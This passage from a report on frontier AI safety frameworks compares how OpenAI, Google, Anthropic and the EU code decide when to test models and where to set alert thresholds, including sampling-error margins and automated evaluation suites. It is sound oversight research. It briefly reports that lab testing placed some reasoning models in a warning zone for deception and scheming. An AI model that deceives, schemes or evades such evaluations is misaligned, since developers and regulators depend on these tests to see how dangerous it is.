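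The most important gap in the definition of effective compute is that it covers pretrained models and does not count what a model gains from later fine-tuning, better prompts or the software that lets it act as an agent. Anthropic had no metric for those gains, so it used elapsed time as a trigger.

### Elapsed time

Version 2.2 also required a full assessment of both existing and new models once Anthropic had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation. A model could therefore come due for testing without being changed, because people had learned how to get more out of it, which none of the compute triggers would detect.

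A time trigger is also the easiest kind to audit, since an outsider needs only two dates to check whether a company kept to it. Its weakness is that the schedule doesn't adjust to how fast models improve. OpenAI's scores on capture-the-flag challenges nearly tripled in three months of 2025, and that entire jump could have fallen within a six-month interval between evaluations.

#### Anthropic's late tests in 2024

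One round of evaluations in 2024 overran its three-month deadline by three days. According to Anthropic, the teams used the extra time to refine their elicitation, which improved the evaluations. Anthropic also found the policy's definition of the interval ambiguous. The new version clarified the definition and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation, which produces poorer results.

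The delay itself was harmless, because at 15-fold annual growth, effective compute rises by about 2% in three days. Rushed elicitation is a more serious problem. It can make a dangerous model look safe, so a company shouldn't trust the results of tests done on time but badly. Anthropic was right to prioritize the quality of the tests over the date.

But doubling the interval was a much bigger change than missing the deadline. At the same rate of growth, effective compute roughly doubles in three months and nearly quadruples in six. The 4x trigger would still start an evaluation after a gain of that size from pretraining. The calendar-based evaluation was the only scheduled check on gains from fine-tuning and better tools, and Anthropic now ran it half as often.

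Anthropic could have kept the three-month trigger and allowed more time to finish the work, because the deadline for finishing tests can be separate from the trigger that starts them. Under version 2.2, which partly separated the two, a full assessment and the decision based on it were "ideally" to be complete within about a month of the model reaching the trigger. Such a rule should specify which event starts the clock, whether the tests have to begin or finish by the date, and who can grant an extension. A team that needs three more days can then ask for them and record the reason, without loosening the rule for every later model.

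### A measured gain on cheap tests

A developer can also run inexpensive tests on each new version and start a full assessment when the scores rise enough. This catches gains from post-training that effective compute leaves out, and it can catch them within days, while assessments on a fixed schedule might take months.

At the end of a post-training run, Google compares later versions of a model with the last fully assessed checkpoint, in what it calls a material capability change assessment. Besides size and benchmark scores, it considers where the version came from and which kinds of input and output it handles. Small gains since that checkpoint add up, as they did under Anthropic's rule.

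Google does a full assessment only if the gain is material and could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. A version that is much better at translation but no better at hacking would meet the first condition but not the second. Google may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to help judge the second condition.

The second condition is new. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, Google committed to a further risk assessment whenever a later version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, until it retired the model or released a more capable one. The reason it gave was that such changes could affect its earlier justification. Version 3.1 makes that effect a separate requirement. Google therefore doesn't have to assess improvements unrelated to the dangers, but its staff must predict whether a gain matters before they have done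 the assessment that would show whether it does.

The definition of a new model matters because a new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first general release, while a later version gets the lighter check. Google treats versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A version with extensive reinforcement learning can therefore count as an update, even if it is very different to use. The lighter check may still flag it, but a full assessment is no longer automatic.

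General benchmarks can also miss the capability gains that should start an evaluation. The capability tests Google described in version 3.0 covered coding, reasoning, use of several languages and efficiency, among other things. A model could become much better at planning laboratory work while its scores on these tests barely changed. Google also gives no figure for a "material" increase, so even an outsider with all the scores could not show that Google should have run a full assessment.

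A narrower test makes a better trigger when the developer knows which skill would have to come first. Under version 2.2, Anthropic reasoned that a model could not automate AI research unless it could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It tested for that ability and would begin testing for the research thresholds by the time a model reached it. But a model might speed up research without passing the programming test, for example by proposing good experiments for people to run.

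### A release or a change in use

Release is the most natural trigger because it gives people outside the company access to the model, and everyone at the company knows when it is due. A later change in how people can use the model can be just as important. For example, publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone retrain it to remove its safeguards, even though the model itself has not changed.

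OpenAI moved to triggers of this kind in April 2025, when version 2 of its Preparedness Framework dropped the 2x compute rule. The change log for that version lists twelve key changes but doesn't mention the rule's removal.

OpenAI's framework instead covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. Its listed triggers, from new frontier models to unexpectedly large gains, are examples of this general principle, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. The principle also covers changes that would not show up in any compute figure, such as letting customers fine-tune a model.

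The principle is partly circular, since someone has to judge whether a model might reach a threshold before testing whether it does. This judgment is easy for a new flagship model and harder for a minor update. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for distilled, fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model it has found to be below High, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. An "unexpectedly" large gain triggers coverage for an update, but OpenAI can only notice such a gain if it measures every update in some way.

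Release triggers also do little about danger that arises during development. OpenAI's framework addresses this by having the company select a suitable checkpoint to test if its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. But this depends on the forecasts being right. The 2023 rule would have started the tests when effective compute doubled, regardless of the forecasts.

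The EU's code has the most detailed rules on what should reopen an assessment after release. A company must carry out the full process before it puts a model on the European market. After that, besides further training and serious incidents, the grounds for repeating it in the European Commission's text include:

- access to new tools or more computing power at the time of use
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
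- a near miss, or a serious incident involving a similar model
- a much better method of testing, or a discovery that the old tests do not reflect real conditions

An incident at one company can therefore require another to reassess its own model. The discovery of a better way to draw out a model's abilities is also a useful trigger, because a model that passed a weak test in January may need testing again in June. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, it only has to finish "within a reasonable amount of time". The six-monthly updates to reports on the most capable models add a time-based trigger as a backup to the others.

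### Comparing the rules

The code also requires companies that sign it to run lighter tests between full assessments, at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life. The European Commission lists examples of what can define these points: time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power used when the model runs) and affordances (the model's tools and permissions). The lighter tests can be automated and need not meet the code's standards for full evaluations.

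The code doesn't make any of these trigger points compulsory or attach numbers to them. Each company chooses its own, but must describe and justify them in its framework and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. The office can therefore challenge a company that has left long gaps between tests. Whether it does so will depend on having staff who know how fast models are improving, and the experts who led the drafting worried that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments.

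| Rule | Effective compute | Time | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 beta | More than 2x | No fixed interval | Major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google, 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning | None with a number |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | 4x | 6 months of fine-tuning and elicitation | Decision of the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | None | None | Covered deployments |
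| Google, version 3.1 (2026) | None | None | First outside release, or a material change in capability |
| EU Code of Practice | Company may choose a compute trigger | Company may choose; reports updated every 6 months for the most capable models | Market release, material changes, serious incidents |

OpenAI and Google have both replaced numerical triggers with judgement, for good reasons. A compute figure is less informative when much of the progress comes from post-training, and the numbers were never very firm. Google, for example, said only that it was "aiming" to test at every sixfold increase in compute, under a framework it planned to have in place by early 2025.

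With a numerical trigger, however, a company has clearly broken its rule if a model reaches 4x and nobody tests it, and an employee can point this out without having to argue about what "material" means. A developer could let staff order a test whenever they think one is necessary, and also set a compute figure and a date at which testing is mandatory. The figures would not have to be exactly right, because testing earlier than necessary takes some effort but does not harm safety. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy worked this way, with two fixed triggers and an officer who could order an assessment at other times.

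The fixed triggers should also become tighter as progress accelerates. Google says it may test more often, or move its alert thresholds, if models improve so quickly that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. The longer a company waits between tests, the further below the danger level it has to set its alert threshold.

### Testing in two stages

Anthropic's version 2.2, Google's current framework and the EU's code all use a lightweight check to decide whether a model needs a full assessment. This makes frequent testing practical, because the developer can check every version automatically and keep its experts for those that have changed.

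Under version 2.2, the cheap check asked only whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have a full assessment, by the compute and time rules above. If it was, Anthropic had to do four things in the full assessment:

1. Make a compelling case that it had identified the most likely and most serious ways the model could lead to disaster.
2. Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that low scores were not due to faults in the tests.
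3. Show that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get sufficiently useful results from a version without its safety training.
4. Forecast how far further training and better elicitation would raise the scores before the next full assessment.

A finding that a model is safe has to hold until a trigger starts the next full test, so Anthropic had to forecast how much the model might improve in the meantime. It described these forecasts as informal and the underlying questions as unsolved.

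An error in the preliminary check is harder to discover than one in the full assessment. If Anthropic could not show in the full assessment that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, so doubt led to more protection. But if the preliminary check put a model below "notably more capable", no further testing was necessary, and Anthropic would have no full assessment to contradict a mistakenly low score.

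The quick check can miss a dangerous capability because the tests are too general, because the model already scores near the maximum, or because evaluators used poor prompts and tools to save time. It can also miss one if someone picks the wrong baseline, or runs the check on one checkpoint and releases another. False alarms matter much less, since the worst result is an unnecessary full assessment. The developer should therefore make the check sensitive and accept that many of the models it flags will prove harmless.

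A full assessment has different weaknesses. It can miss a threat that nobody thought of, or its elicitation can be rushed, as Anthropic found in 2024. It can also finish too late. At 15-fold annual growth, effective compute rises by about a quarter in a month, so a model still in training may have changed by the time the experts finish. Something could also go wrong during that month if the company's staff are already using the model for practical work.

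A dangerous model is caught only if both stages flag it, so the misses from each stage add up. Suppose the first check flags 90% of dangerous models, and the full assessment identifies 90% of the dangerous models it examines. Together they catch only 81% (0.9 × 0.9). More than half of the missed models never receive a full assessment, so even a perfect one would raise the total only to 90%.

Several measures can reduce this risk. A time limit forces a full assessment whatever the initial check shows, so a mistake lasts for months rather than indefinitely. The developer can include a few tests of dangerous skills in the initial check, as Google sometimes does, rather than rely on general benchmarks alone. It can also run full assessments on a few randomly chosen versions that the initial check cleared. If one of them is close to a threshold, the developer learns that the initial check is missing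 important changes and can lower the bar for a full assessment.

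## Setting the score that raises an alarm

A capability threshold is described in words, but a test produces a number, so a developer has to decide which score would mean that a model may be close to the threshold. Ideally, the developer would start from an acceptable level of risk, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, based on long experience of how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that AI companies cannot yet do this because they have little historical data and AI could fail in new ways. Most of them instead use a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk. The forum, an industry body, still lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold as an open question.

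### From a threat to a number

TroubleshootingBench, the OpenAI biology test with an alert threshold of 36.4%, shows how a company can get from one to the other.

The threat in this case is a novice making a known biological weapon. Under its framework, OpenAI treats a model as High in biology if it meaningfully helps someone with only a basic technical background do this. A novice may be able to find written instructions, but laboratory work often fails for reasons the instructions do not mention and scientists learn to recognise through practice. One skill the novice lacks is therefore working out why an experiment went wrong.

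To test for that skill, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and microbiology to write down procedures they had used in the laboratory. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly so that a model could not simply have memorised the answer. They then wrote three questions for each procedure, each introducing a realistic mistake, such as a poor way of homogenising a sample, and describing the failed result. After independent review, OpenAI had 52 procedures and 156 questions. Twelve other experts provided a human baseline, and OpenAI set its alert threshold at their 80th-percentile score, which is about 57 correct answers.

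A model that outscores four in five experts on these questions could plausibly give a novice the help an experienced colleague would. But the capability threshold concerns what a novice could achieve with that help, which the test doesn't measure directly because no novices take part. The alert threshold is the experts' 80th percentile score. With 12 experts, that score depends mostly on the third- and fourth-best results, so a different dozen people could have moved it by several points. The alert threshold also includes no separate margin for measurement error or for progress before the next test.

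Different tests of the same skill can give different results. On OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions about serious errors in published procedures, the median expert scored 42%, and every model OpenAI compared scored lower. On a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, every model beat the median expert's 22.1%. The virology questions are extremely hard for people, since according to Epoch AI, a research group, the experts were virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. A developer that used only one of these tests could conclude that its model was well above expert level or still below it, depending on which test it chose.

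An alert threshold also means little unless the developer specifies the number of attempts, because a model's score depends on how many it gets. OpenAI's Cyber Range allows 16, so a model with a 10% chance on each attempt will pass a scenario 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). On CVE-Bench, which OpenAI scores by single attempts, a model with the same chance would get 10%. Counting the best of many attempts makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while single attempts are a better guide if one failure could give the attacker away.

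### Other ways to draw the line

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, Anthropic published alert thresholds for most of its tests. These alert thresholds relate to several capability thresholds, and Anthropic derived them in more than one way.

| Test | Where Anthropic drew the line | Claude Opus 4.5's result |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks in acquiring, designing and synthesising a virus | Below 50% rules out danger, above 80% indicates it | 84.5% and 91.2% on two tasks |
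| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1% | 47.7% |
| Designing virus DNA that gets past screening | A workable design for at least one virus that evades several screening methods | No design that was both workable and undetected |
| Experts planning how to reconstruct a difficult virus | More than twice the score of people without the model, or fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 | 1.97 times the score, 5.8 critical errors |
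| AI research tasks | 0.6 | 0.604 |
| Hard programming problems | More than half of 45 | 21 |

The long virology tasks have two thresholds, 50% and 80%. Anthropic considers the danger ruled out if a model scores below 50%, and it needs more evidence if the score is between 50% and 80%. A developer with a single threshold at 50% would have to treat scores of 51% and 95% the same way.

For some AI research tasks, Anthropic converted scores into the time a person would need to achieve them. In one task, the model has to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a fourfold speedup would take a person about an hour and a 200-fold speedup about eight hours. It set the alert threshold at a 100-fold speedup, and Opus 4.5's best attempt reached 252-fold. The conversion makes scores easier to interpret, but it is only as accurate as the time estimates.

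Anthropic could not find a sensible alarm score for one test, which asks about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Biologists with PhDs scored 14% on a subset of the questions, and Opus 4.5 scored 52.4% on the test. Anthropic expects that a model with a low score could not help invent a new weapon, but it did not know how high a score would show that a model could help. Comparing each model with the one before does not solve the problem because, as Anthropic warned, a series of small gains can hide the crossing of an important threshold (a "frog-boiling effect").

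### A margin for sampling error

Three of the results in the table are very close to the line. In the virus-planning trial, for example, people with the model scored an average of 0.668. The control group's score works out at about 0.339, so an average of 0.678 would have reached the line. A difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance in which experts were in which group.

Every test contains some luck of this kind because it uses a limited number of tasks. Suppose a model would succeed on 50% of all the tasks of a certain type, and a developer tests it on 100 of them. If the tasks are independent, meaning that success on one does not make success on another more likely, the standard error of the score is

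√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. In about 95% of runs, the score will be within two standard errors of the true rate, or roughly 40% to 60%.

Now suppose the developer believes a model becomes dangerous at a true success rate of 60%. A score of 58% would not show that the model is safe, since a dangerous model could easily score that low by chance. To rule out a true rate of p with 95% confidence on n tasks, the score must be no higher than about

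p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.6 and n = 100, this gives about 52%, so the developer should set its alert threshold there, eight percentage points below the level it worries about.

The margin increases false alarms. A harmless model with a true rate of 50% would score above 52% in roughly a third of runs. Using more tasks reduces both false alarms and missed dangerous models. With 400 tasks, the developer could raise the alert threshold to 56% and still miss a dangerous model only 5% of the time, while the harmless model would trigger the alarm in fewer than one in a hundred runs.

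Real test questions are rarely independent. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions in groups of three, each group based on one laboratory procedure, and a model that understands the procedure may get all three right. If the questions were independent, OpenAI could rule out a true rate of 36.4% with a score of about 30% or lower. If a model always got all three questions in a group right or all three wrong, the test would be no more informative than one with 52 independent questions, and the score would have to be about 25% or lower.

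Repeating a test does not remove all of this error. Anthropic averages 10 trials on its 45 hard programming problems, which reduces the luck in individual attempts but not the error from testing only 45 problems. To rule out a true rate of 50% on programming work in general, Anthropic would need the model to solve at most about 16 or 17 of them. Opus 4.5 solved 21, which was below Anthropic's line but too close to it to rule out a true rate of 50%.

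Small differences between models deserve the same caution. The three-point gap on CVE-Bench between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex equals one challenge out of 34. OpenAI considered GPT-5.2-Codex better at hacking than its earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but GPT-5.2-Codex failed two Cyber Range scenarios that the earlier model had passed.

### A margin for progress between tests

Even a perfectly accurate score becomes outdated as models improve, so the alert threshold also needs a margin for progress before the next test. When an ability doubles at a steady rate, it grows over the interval between tests by a factor of

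2^(T/d),

where T is the interval and d is the doubling time. METR's measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, and later estimates are closer to four months.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. To find the task length that should raise the alarm, the developer divides eight hours by the factor by which it expects task length to grow before the next test.

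| Time between tests | Doubling time | Growth between tests | Task length that should raise the alarm | Alert threshold on a 100-task test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 89 days | 4.1x | 1.9 hours | 31% |
| Six months | Four months | 2.8x | 2.8 hours | 37% |
| One month | 89 days | 1.3x | 6.3 hours | 48% |
| One month | Four months | 1.2x | 6.7 hours | 49% |

Most tests produce a percentage, which cannot grow fourfold from 50%, so the developer also needs to know how many points a model gains with each doubling. The last column assumes an illustrative ten points per doubling. Each alert threshold is calculated by subtracting the expected progress from a danger level of 60% and then applying the margin for sampling error. Sampling error accounts for most of the gap between the alert threshold and the danger level when tests are monthly, while expected progress accounts for most of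 it when they are every six months.

The interval should also include the time a developer needs to respond. If a full assessment takes a month and adding new safeguards takes another, then on a six-month testing schedule, eight months pass between one test and safeguards against what the next test finds. At a doubling time of 89 days, the ability would grow 6.7-fold in that time. A company that wants to keep a small safety buffer therefore has to respond quickly as well as test often.

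The assumption that scores grow steadily can fail badly. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% to 76% in about three months, or roughly one doubling at the faster rate. If OpenAI had expected ten points per doubling, it would have predicted a score of about 37%. A model could have gone from well below the alert threshold to far above the danger level between two quarterly tests. OpenAI published those figures in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, where it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It had stopped relying on an alert threshold to decide when to start preparing.

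### Gains after the test

A model can also become more capable without expensive retraining, because people find better ways to use it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the effect of five kinds of improvement: giving a model tools, writing better prompts, building software that organises its work, choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning it on better data.

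An improvement's **compute-equivalent gain** is C′/C, where C is the compute used to train a model that reaches a certain score with the improvement, and C′ is the training compute needed to reach that score without it. In one example, researchers had a model propose 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem and trained a second model, called a verifier, to pick the one most likely to be right. A small model with a verifier beat a large model without one. The large model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but using it made each answer take about 200 times as much compute.

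Most of the improvements had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks and needed no training. Teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools gave a gain of more than 20 on some benchmarks and used about 0.1% of the training compute. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, which means many people who could not afford to train a frontier model could still make one more capable.

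Individual figures are unreliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose results they used had reasons to choose benchmarks that favored their methods. A gain can also be large because extra training compute hardly helps on a particular test. One method, which fine-tuned a model on scientific papers and took the most common of many answers, had an estimated gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible. Developers also cannot multiply the gains from different methods, because improvements to the same skill probably overlap.

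The figures are also from 2023. Developers now train many models to reason step by step, so those models' scores already include the gain from doing so. A safety buffer has to cover only the improvements that the test did not include. This is one reason to test with the best available tools and prompts, since better elicitation leaves less unexpected improvement for the buffer to cover.

Recent models still benefit greatly from the software around them. OpenAI attributed part of GPT-5.2-Codex's record score on professional hacking puzzles to compaction, a technique that lets a model work coherently on tasks too long for its working memory. When Anthropic surveyed 18 of its technical staff about Opus 4.5, most said they would rather lose the model than Claude Code, the programming tool they used it with. Anthropic concluded that the tool contributed more to their productivity than the model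 did. This conclusion may overstate the tool's importance, because staff who lost Opus 4.5 could presumably have used an earlier model.

The buffer size needed also depends on what the developer can do after release. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for dangerous new uses and restrict features or access, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that it could therefore use a smaller buffer. If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, so the buffer has to cover everything people may later learn to do with the model.

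### The buffer Anthropic could not demonstrate

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. One of its precautions was a very low standard for success. According to Davidson and colleagues, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached the alert threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model could therefore set off the alarm with an average success rate of only 5%, by succeeding one time in ten on half the tasks and never on the others.

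Such a low standard works only if the model gets many attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task and the developer lets it try ten times, there is about a 35% chance that it will fail every time (0.9¹⁰). The developer would then wrongly record that the model could not do the task.

A low alert threshold also does not show that a model with six times the effective compute would still be below the capability threshold, as a sixfold buffer requires. No such model existed when Anthropic ran the tests, so it would have had to predict the model's scores from those of weaker ones. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not make such predictions confidently. It had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead.

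Any developer that sets a buffer faces this problem, because a buffer is a forecast about a model that nobody has built. An exact number can make that forecast look better supported than it is. Compute-equivalent gains make forecasting harder, since a single new technique could use up a sixfold buffer without any increase in training compute. But once a developer has trained a model with about six times the effective compute of an earlier one, it can compare the scores with its forecast and adjust its next buffer if the forecast was too low.

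### Three alarm systems

OpenAI, Google and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, all use warning levels below the level of serious danger, but reaching one has different consequences in each system.

OpenAI's alert thresholds apply only to its automated tests. A score below the threshold can be enough for its Safety Advisory Group to end the inquiry, but a score above it does not settle the question. Setting the threshold too high is therefore a more serious mistake than setting it too low. OpenAI says it wants evaluations with high precision (few of the models they flag are harmless) and high recall (they miss few dangerous models). For a test of a given size, moving the threshold to improve one usually worsens the other.

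Google links its alert thresholds to the time until its next full assessment. In April 2026 it also added lower danger levels, called tracked capability levels, for significant but less severe risks. These cover weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment. For AI research, Google can also look at how much its models speed up its own work. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort than Google does into using AI for AI research, though they might try much harder than its testers to misuse a model in other ways.

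Google can move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, which is useful when a test turns out to be too easy. It may do this only if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. But Google judges both conditions itself, at a time when it has an interest in finding the model safe. A score from a harder test would support the change better than a new judgment about the old test.

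Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses two lines to separate three zones. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an intolerable level of risk. A developer can release a model in the green zone as usual while continuing to monitor it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both. Crossing the yellow line therefore leads directly to safeguards, while an alert at OpenAI or Google leads to closer study.

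Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models up to July 2025, from companies including Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For self-replication, and for deception and scheming, most were green, but some models trained to reason at length were yellow. In biology and chemistry, the lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and said it would need more detailed threat models to be sure. Even with two lines, then, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed the lower one. Models have improved so much since these tests that the results are weak evidence about current ones.

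### How low the alarm should be

The main argument for a low alert threshold is that a missed danger usually costs far more than an unnecessary investigation. Let p be the probability that a model with a certain score is dangerous, L the cost of missing the danger and c the cost of an unnecessary response. If the response would prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, or

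p > c / (c + L).

If missing the danger would do a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary response, the developer should respond once the probability of danger reaches about 1%. Nobody can estimate these harms precisely, but under the formula, the right alert threshold depends on the response it triggers. A week of expert testing justifies a much lower threshold than a halt to development. An unnecessary halt might do half as much harm as a missed danger, in which case halting would make sense only above a probability of about 33%.

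Anthropic acted on this reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said the decision was a precaution, because the model had done well enough on its tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, acknowledged in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that it was not certain the danger existed. With a higher alert threshold, Anthropic would have released the model without those protections while the question was still open.

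One argument against a low threshold is that every model soon exceeds it, so the alarm no longer gives the developer useful information. By the time OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex, every model in its comparison had already beaten the experts on SecureBio's virology questions, so another high score on that test could not distinguish a dangerous model from its predecessors. A low threshold can also trigger burdensome safeguards for a model that is hardly more dangerous than the last. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to GPT-5.2-Codex, although only the newer model got High safeguards. Irregular described the High classification as a conservative choice that early-warning scores could trigger. Both models may have needed the safeguards, so OpenAI was not necessarily wrong to add them.

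Frequent alarms can also leave a company relying on weaker evidence. Anthropic set the alert threshold on its AI research tasks at 0.6 because it was confident that a model scoring lower could not replace an entry-level researcher, and it planned to look more closely at any model that scored higher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and also reached most of the alert thresholds on a separate set of research tests. Anthropic then looked more closely, mainly by surveying 18 employees, which gave it less objective evidence than the tests had. None thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher, although two called it nearly a complete replacement, with significant caveats. The survey was new, and Anthropic expected to change both its design and its alert thresholds.

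A developer can get most of the benefit of a low alarm score by setting two thresholds. Reaching the lower one triggers a few days of expert testing, and reaching the higher one triggers safeguards immediately, even if the experts have not finished. The developer should have a harder test ready before models reach the lower threshold, because otherwise the experts will have little to add to a score that is already too high to be reassuring.

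## Building and running the automated suite

An automated suite scores a checkpoint, and its builders make many small choices that can each move a score by several points. In an invented example, a company is training a model called Heron, and its suite has 300 tasks: 120 in biology, 100 in cybersecurity and 80 in AI research. The model attempts every task 10 times in each of two setups, for a total of 6,000 runs.

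### Preparing the checkpoint

Whenever the company saves a checkpoint, its training software adds an entry to a register. The entry holds the date, the earlier checkpoint it came from, an estimate of effective compute and a fingerprint of the weights. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A script compares the entry with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. Checkpoint Heron-7 has 4.3 times the effective compute of that one, which is above the company's trigger of 4, so the script starts the suite. Months later, anyone with access can use the fingerprint to check whether the company released the model it tested.

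Before the tests begin, the company needs a version of Heron-7 that rarely refuses, because in an automated hacking test, a model that declines to attack gets the same zero as one that doesn't know how. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. The team included staff from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and its American counterpart, CAISI. They ran the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench, a public hacking test, 10 times each and got unexpectedly low scores. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found models declining key steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway.

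Developers avoid most refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September, shows two difficulties with this. Anthropic took several scores in its automated tests on known biological weapons from a helpful-only snapshot that was older than the released model, though it calls the snapshot representative. The helpful-only version also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic does not think this significantly affected its conclusions.

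The company in the example makes its low-refusal version from Heron-7 itself and gives both versions the same 50 harmless tasks. If the low-refusal version does worse, the extra training has damaged it, and its scores on the dangerous tasks will be too low.

### What a test consists of

CAISI, METR and the UK institute all run tests in Inspect, free software that the UK institute develops with a company called Meridian Labs. The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* builds every test from the same parts:

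- The dataset is a table of tasks. Each row has a prompt and a target, which is either the right answer or guidance on how to mark one.
- The solver produces the answer. It can be a single request to the model, or an agent that reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats until it submits something.
- The scorer compares the answer with the target.
- The sandbox is an isolated environment where the model's commands run. A simple question set doesn't need one.

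In the documentation's capture-the-flag example, each row has a puzzle and its files. The solver gives the model a command line and Python, allows three submissions and stops after 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the hidden text appears in the answer. The definition takes about a dozen lines of code, and a tester can switch models by changing one name in the command.

Inspect logs each test. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the log contains the model and settings, the solver's steps, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), any errors, and the input, output, target and score of every attempt. If someone changes a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and can record who changed it and why. An auditor could therefore see that a company had lowered several scores the day after an alarm. This helps more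 against carelessness than against fraud, because anyone who controls the log file can also change it without the editing function.

#### The shared collection

Testers can take some of their tests from public collections. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining one such collection, Inspect Evals, which then had more than 70 tests. By the following spring it had over 120, and its maintainers could no longer keep them all working in one software package. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons. First, a test must stay the same for years for its scores to be comparable, but each test depends on other software, and locking the versions one test needs can break another. Second, checking the quality of every submission thoroughly took too much effort.

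Since 8 May 2026, new tests have stayed in their authors' own repositories, and Inspect Evals only lists them. Authors must pin any outside files their test uses so that it always loads the same version. Most quality checks now inform users rather than block a listing, so a company that picks a test from the register has to judge for itself whether the test is sound. The older tests are still in the package. The release page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), dated 23 November, names Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, as the maintainer. Generality Labs accepts code changes only from approved contributors and asks anyone else who finds a fault to upload logs that demonstrate it.

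### Which tests run without people

A test automates well if a program can recognise success. That is easiest in cybersecurity, where the real activity also takes place on computers.

| Field | Automates well | Automates badly | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Question sets, planning tasks, sequence design with a calculable result | Laboratory work, whether a designed virus would function | Success depends on living material and manual skill |
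| Cybersecurity | Capture-the-flag tasks, exploits for known flaws, cyber ranges | Attacks on defended networks in daily use | Defenders react, and real networks are untidy |
| AI research | Programming, making code faster, training a small model | Choosing what to study, running a long project | Nobody knows for months whether the choice was good |

#### Biology

The simplest biology tests are question sets. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* catalogue includes one with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A program can mark thousands of such answers in seconds, but a model may answer every question correctly and still be unable to plan work that uses this knowledge.

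Anthropic's longer virology tasks resemble the threat more closely, because the model has to design the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two tasks, both above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80. It scored 0.58 on the virology questions with images, more than twice the experts' average.

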